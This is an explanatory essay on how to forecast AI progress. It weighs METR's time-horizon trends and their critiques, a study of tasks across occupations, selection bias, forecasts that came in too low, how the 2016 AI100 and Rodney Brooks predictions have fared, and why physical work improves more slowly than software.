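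In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more tasks, the time horizon of the leading models still doubled every 196 days over the long run. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once trial-and-error training took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets.

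Projections depend heavily on which of these two rates is used. A horizon of 16 hours that doubled every 196 days would reach about 770 hours, or 19 working weeks, after three years. If it grew tenfold a year, it would reach 16,000 hours, or eight working years, in the same time. Both projections come from the same measurements and differ only in which past period the forecaster expects to continue.

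METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current collection has too few long tasks. There were also few tasks at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range from one to four hours, where the leading models made their progress in 2025. Results have also become more sensitive to the method of analysis as models solve more of the collection. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. That is a modest change for this measure, equal to about two months of growth at the long-run rate.

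A more fundamental criticism is that each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship, and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

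Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the results matched METR's trend almost perfectly after rescaling. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how much the models have improved, but an uneven guide to how much more work they can do. They also see no reason to expect the relationship between ability and human time to stay the same for tasks longer than METR has tested. A projection to month-long projects therefore extends both the trend and this relationship beyond the evidence.

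These results come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They don't cover factory work or any other physical work. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that the time a task takes a person may not be the right measure of its difficulty for robots. A person can untangle a cable in seconds, but this may be harder for a robot than an hour of simple lifting.

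### How rates differ between kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used published test results to compare trends in several fields. Horizons for software, mathematics competitions and science questions were doubling every two to six months. For tasks done by operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. Tesla's driver-assistance system improved most slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. Over five years, doubling every 20 months multiplies a horizon by eight, while doubling every four months multiplies it by about 33,000.

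The Tesla figure is rough because METR calculated it from how far owners reported driving before they had to take over, and owners may use the system mostly where they expect it to work. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo did not publish the figures needed for the comparison. Still, driving was the only physical work in METR's main findings, and it improved several times more slowly than work on a computer.

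*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of ordinary work, gives a different picture of progress. It covered more than 6,000 tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. Workers provided realistic examples of the tasks, 41 language models produced answers, and people with experience of the job rated each answer from 1 to 9, giving over 60,000 ratings in all. Sixty per cent of answers scored 7 or more, meaning that a manager would accept the work without changes.

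The title refers to two ways automation could arrive. If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, each new model suddenly becomes able to do a range of tasks that earlier ones could not, like a crashing wave. If success falls only gently, better models improve on all tasks together, like a rising tide. Mertens and colleagues found the second pattern, with a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60 per cent in mid-2024 to above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

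The doubling time is a poor measure of speed when the curve is flat, because if long tasks are hardly more difficult than short ones, a slight improvement lets a model match its old success rate on much longer tasks. The doubling time in this study was only 2.7 months, less than half of METR's long-run figure, but each doubling represented a much smaller improvement. By METR's estimate, doubling the length of a software task multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8, while in the workers' ratings it multiplied them by only 1.08. A year's progress at METR's long-run rate would therefore roughly triple a model's odds of success on a given software task. Progress in the workers' ratings was much slower despite the shorter doubling time, raising the odds of success by about 43 per cent in a year.

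Errors in workers' estimates of task length could have made the curve look flatter than it is. But to explain the whole difference from METR's results, a typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible. They prefer to measure progress by the failure rate, which halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

If that continues, leading models will complete 88 to 97 per cent of these tasks acceptably by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario, because growth in computing may slow. However, it may not be an upper limit, because their data end in the third quarter of 2025, just before the period when, by METR's estimate, Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Even at 97 per cent, about one piece of work in 33 would need correcting.

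The study is more relevant to industry than METR's, but less than its list of occupations suggests. About 7 per cent of the ratings were for jobs in production, construction, repair, transport and farming, and the study left out purely physical tasks. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any group, at 69 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for legal work. This result shows that the models could produce an acceptable repair plan, but the study did not test whether they could carry out the repair.

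| Measure | Work covered | Physical work covered | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity | None | Task length doubles every 196 days |
| METR's comparison of fields | Software, mathematics, science questions, computer use and driving | Driving | Task length doubles every 2 to 6 months for software and reasoning, and every 20 months for driving |
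| Mertens and colleagues | Written tasks from most US occupations | None, though some jobs are physical | Failures halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years |

### First steps and selected trends

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research for decades, called the kind of reasoning behind such projections the first-step fallacy. Researchers succeed at something simple, then assume that this success is the first step on a continuous path to their goal. In an example he took from his brother Stuart, the first monkey to climb a tree was not making progress towards the moon. Even if monkeys climbed higher every year, the trend would not help predict spaceflight.

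Whether the objection applies depends on why the present system falls short of the goal. If the bracket camera misses scratches because it has seen too few examples, more photographs will continue to improve it. If the scratches are too fine for its lens, the camera has reached an error floor, and years of steady improvement on larger scratches are no evidence that it will ever find them. Engineers can't tell which is the case from a trend line, but they often can by looking at the failures.

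In software, early progress has continued. According to Margondai and colleagues, the 2025 AI Index reported that on a set of research-engineering tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Agents' measured horizons have since grown to 16 hours and beyond, with no sign of a barrier at the lengths METR can test reliably. This counts against the argument, reasonable at the time for someone who suspected a first-step fallacy, that long projects needed something the agents lacked.

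Selection is also a problem, because people tend to draw trend lines for technologies that have improved. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had shown no statistically significant fall. Among these were crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14 per cent a year. Their margins of error therefore apply to technologies already known to be improving. Someone choosing a technology in advance also risks picking one that doesn't improve.

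Chance alone can produce a convincing trend. With a K of 0.3 and ten years of data, a technology with no underlying improvement has about a one in six chance of appearing to improve by 9 per cent a year or more. If a consultant looks at 60 such technologies and presents the best ten, every chart will show improvement even though all the trends are due to chance.

METR acknowledges a similar risk in its comparison of fields. Researchers may publish benchmarks for tasks where they expect progress soon, and benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which also makes them easier to train on. In industry, the applications with the longest records are the ones customers kept paying for. An inspection system that a supplier abandoned in 2021, for example, would have no 2026 accuracy figure to lower the average.

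### Forecasts that were too low

Most forecasters have recently underestimated progress in AI. If first steps usually led nowhere and published trends were mostly a product of selection, those who trusted recent progress should have expected far too much. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked AI forecasts covering the previous 18 months. The public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) had underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but were still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much.

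Todd was more optimistic than most, but he also underestimated progress. He predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 per cent by September. The odds of a model solving a problem were about 33 times higher than he had forecast. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they were already earning $100 billion a year in July.

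This is strong evidence against dismissing all trends in AI as hype, but weaker support for projecting them far ahead. Eighteen months is a short test, and the forecasts were not independent. If reasoning models improved faster than anyone expected, that one surprise would have made hundreds of forecasts too low at once, much as a single shock in Farmer and Lafond's model shifts every later year. The revenue forecast measured sales, which can grow faster than ability. Mathematics and software sales are also very different from industrial tasks such as stamping brackets.

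Forecasts for the rest of the decade still vary widely. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November has since made the last possibility look more likely, at least for well-specified tasks.

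### The 2016 forecasts after ten years

AI100's first panel made forecasts for 2030, so they still have time to come true. But ten of the fourteen years they cover have passed, which is long enough to score them provisionally.

| Forecast in 2016 | Position in late 2026 | Provisional score |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless transport will "soon be commonplace" | Waymo operates in 15 US cities | Right direction, too early |
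| Drones will help to deliver online purchases | Services run in parts of some US cities, but vans carry nearly all parcels | Right direction, too early |
| Special-purpose robots will deliver packages, clean offices and improve security, but only in narrow uses | Narrow machines are on sale, while robots for general housework are still in trials | About right |
| Purely end-to-end deep learning will reach its limits and older methods will return | Deep learning is the basis of the leading general models | Mostly wrong so far |

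The panel based its forecast for cars on recent progress. It noted that in 2004 every team failed to complete a desert course in a driverless vehicle competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. By 2016 Google's cars had driven more than 1.5 million miles. The panel called the progress between 2004 and 2012 "speedy and surprising", and cited another report's prediction that driverless cars would be widely adopted by 2020. The same line of work did lead to driverless taxis that are safer than human drivers, so the forecast was not a first-step fallacy. But this took much longer than the early pace suggested, because rare hazards took years to deal with. The United States has more than 300 cities with over 100,000 people, so a service in 15 cities is still some way from reaching the "typical North American city" the panel described.

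The panel was more careful about drones than its executive summary suggests. It said questions remained about safety rules, and it did not expect flying vehicles to become a common way for people to travel by 2030, which has been correct so far. It was also restrained about home robots. Sixteen million Roomba vacuum cleaners had been sold by then, but the panel observed that the many other uses people had once expected for home robots had not appeared. It thought research on robot arms might be applicable in homes "perhaps around 2025", which is close to the date of Figure's trials, although those robots still failed often.

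The panel's least accurate forecast was about the most important technology, systems that learn a task from raw data to final answer with no hand-built parts in between. It expected researchers to recognise the "inevitable limitations" of these systems. Ten years later, the study's third panel attributed the main advances in generative AI to training deep networks at ever larger scale.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, sat on the 2016 panel. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. According to *Rodney Brooks Prediction Scorecard for 2023* (2023), each is a prediction that something will happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime, which he takes to mean after 2050.

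These three kinds of prediction fail in different ways, which makes the record hard to interpret. A prediction of "no earlier than 2030" fails only if progress is faster than Brooks expected, so he is right whether the event happens in 2031, in 2090 or never. A long run of successes with such predictions shows that he was not too pessimistic, but only his "by" predictions can test whether he was too optimistic.

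His doubts looked well founded at the start of 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) said sceptics about driverless taxis had been "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered the cars off the streets. It also quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter, a collapse in interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". Neither judgement has held up. Cruise lost its permit, but Waymo kept driving and grew rapidly, and investment in AI boomed.

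Brooks takes some account of this in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), which has sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he failed to foresee in 2018. In a mid-2026 update, he settled three of his self-driving predictions before their dates arrived. Nine remain, six with dates from 2031 to 2045 and three about events he does not expect to see in his lifetime, so the main test of his predictions is still to come.

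Brooks (2026) has made new predictions for the period up to January 2036. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, he names Waymo and Amazon's Zoox as the only companies that will decide whether driverless cars succeed in the United States, and he treats the rate of human intervention as the key measure. By that measure, Waymo made no progress in California between the second and third quarters of 2026.

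### Physical and digital work

These cases suggest that forecasters have been too optimistic about machines that move through the world and too pessimistic about software. The 2016 panel expected progress on cars and drones too soon and underestimated deep learning. Todd's forecasters underestimated mathematics scores and software sales. In an older case, Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in America were too low by a factor of about three.

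There are good reasons to expect software to improve faster than physical machines. A developer can release a better language model to every customer on the same day, while a robot maker has to build, deliver and repair each machine. A language model can make millions of attempts overnight, and most of its mistakes do little harm, but a self-driving car's mistakes can kill people. Mechanical parts also get cheaper more slowly than computing does. Forecasters who had recently watched either software or machines improve may have wrongly expected the other to improve at the same rate.

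The pattern has important exceptions. Reading a scan is digital work, but Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists was far too optimistic. AI100's panel judged that year that a radiologist would probably still have to look at the images, because of strict regulation and the fine judgements involved. Driverless taxis are physical, but the sceptics of early 2024 underestimated them. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic even about software. A handful of well-known forecasts is also a biased sample, since people remember the ones that failed badly.

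How serious a mistake would be and how much installation a system needs seem to explain these cases better than whether the work is physical. Radiology software produces only an image and a score, but an error can kill a patient, and each hospital has to test the software and fit it into its routines. Robot vacuum cleaners do physical work, but their mistakes are harmless and they need little installation, so millions of people had bought one by 2016.

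Most industrial systems combine parts that improve at different rates, so a forecaster has to project each part separately. In the valve factory example, design and labelling took three weeks, and installation and testing took seven. Suppose better models halve the time for design and labelling every year, while the time for installation and testing falls by 10 per cent a year. After five years the whole job would take a little over four weeks, which is a reduction of about 16 per cent a year. A forecaster who applied the software's rate to the whole job would expect it to take less than two working days.
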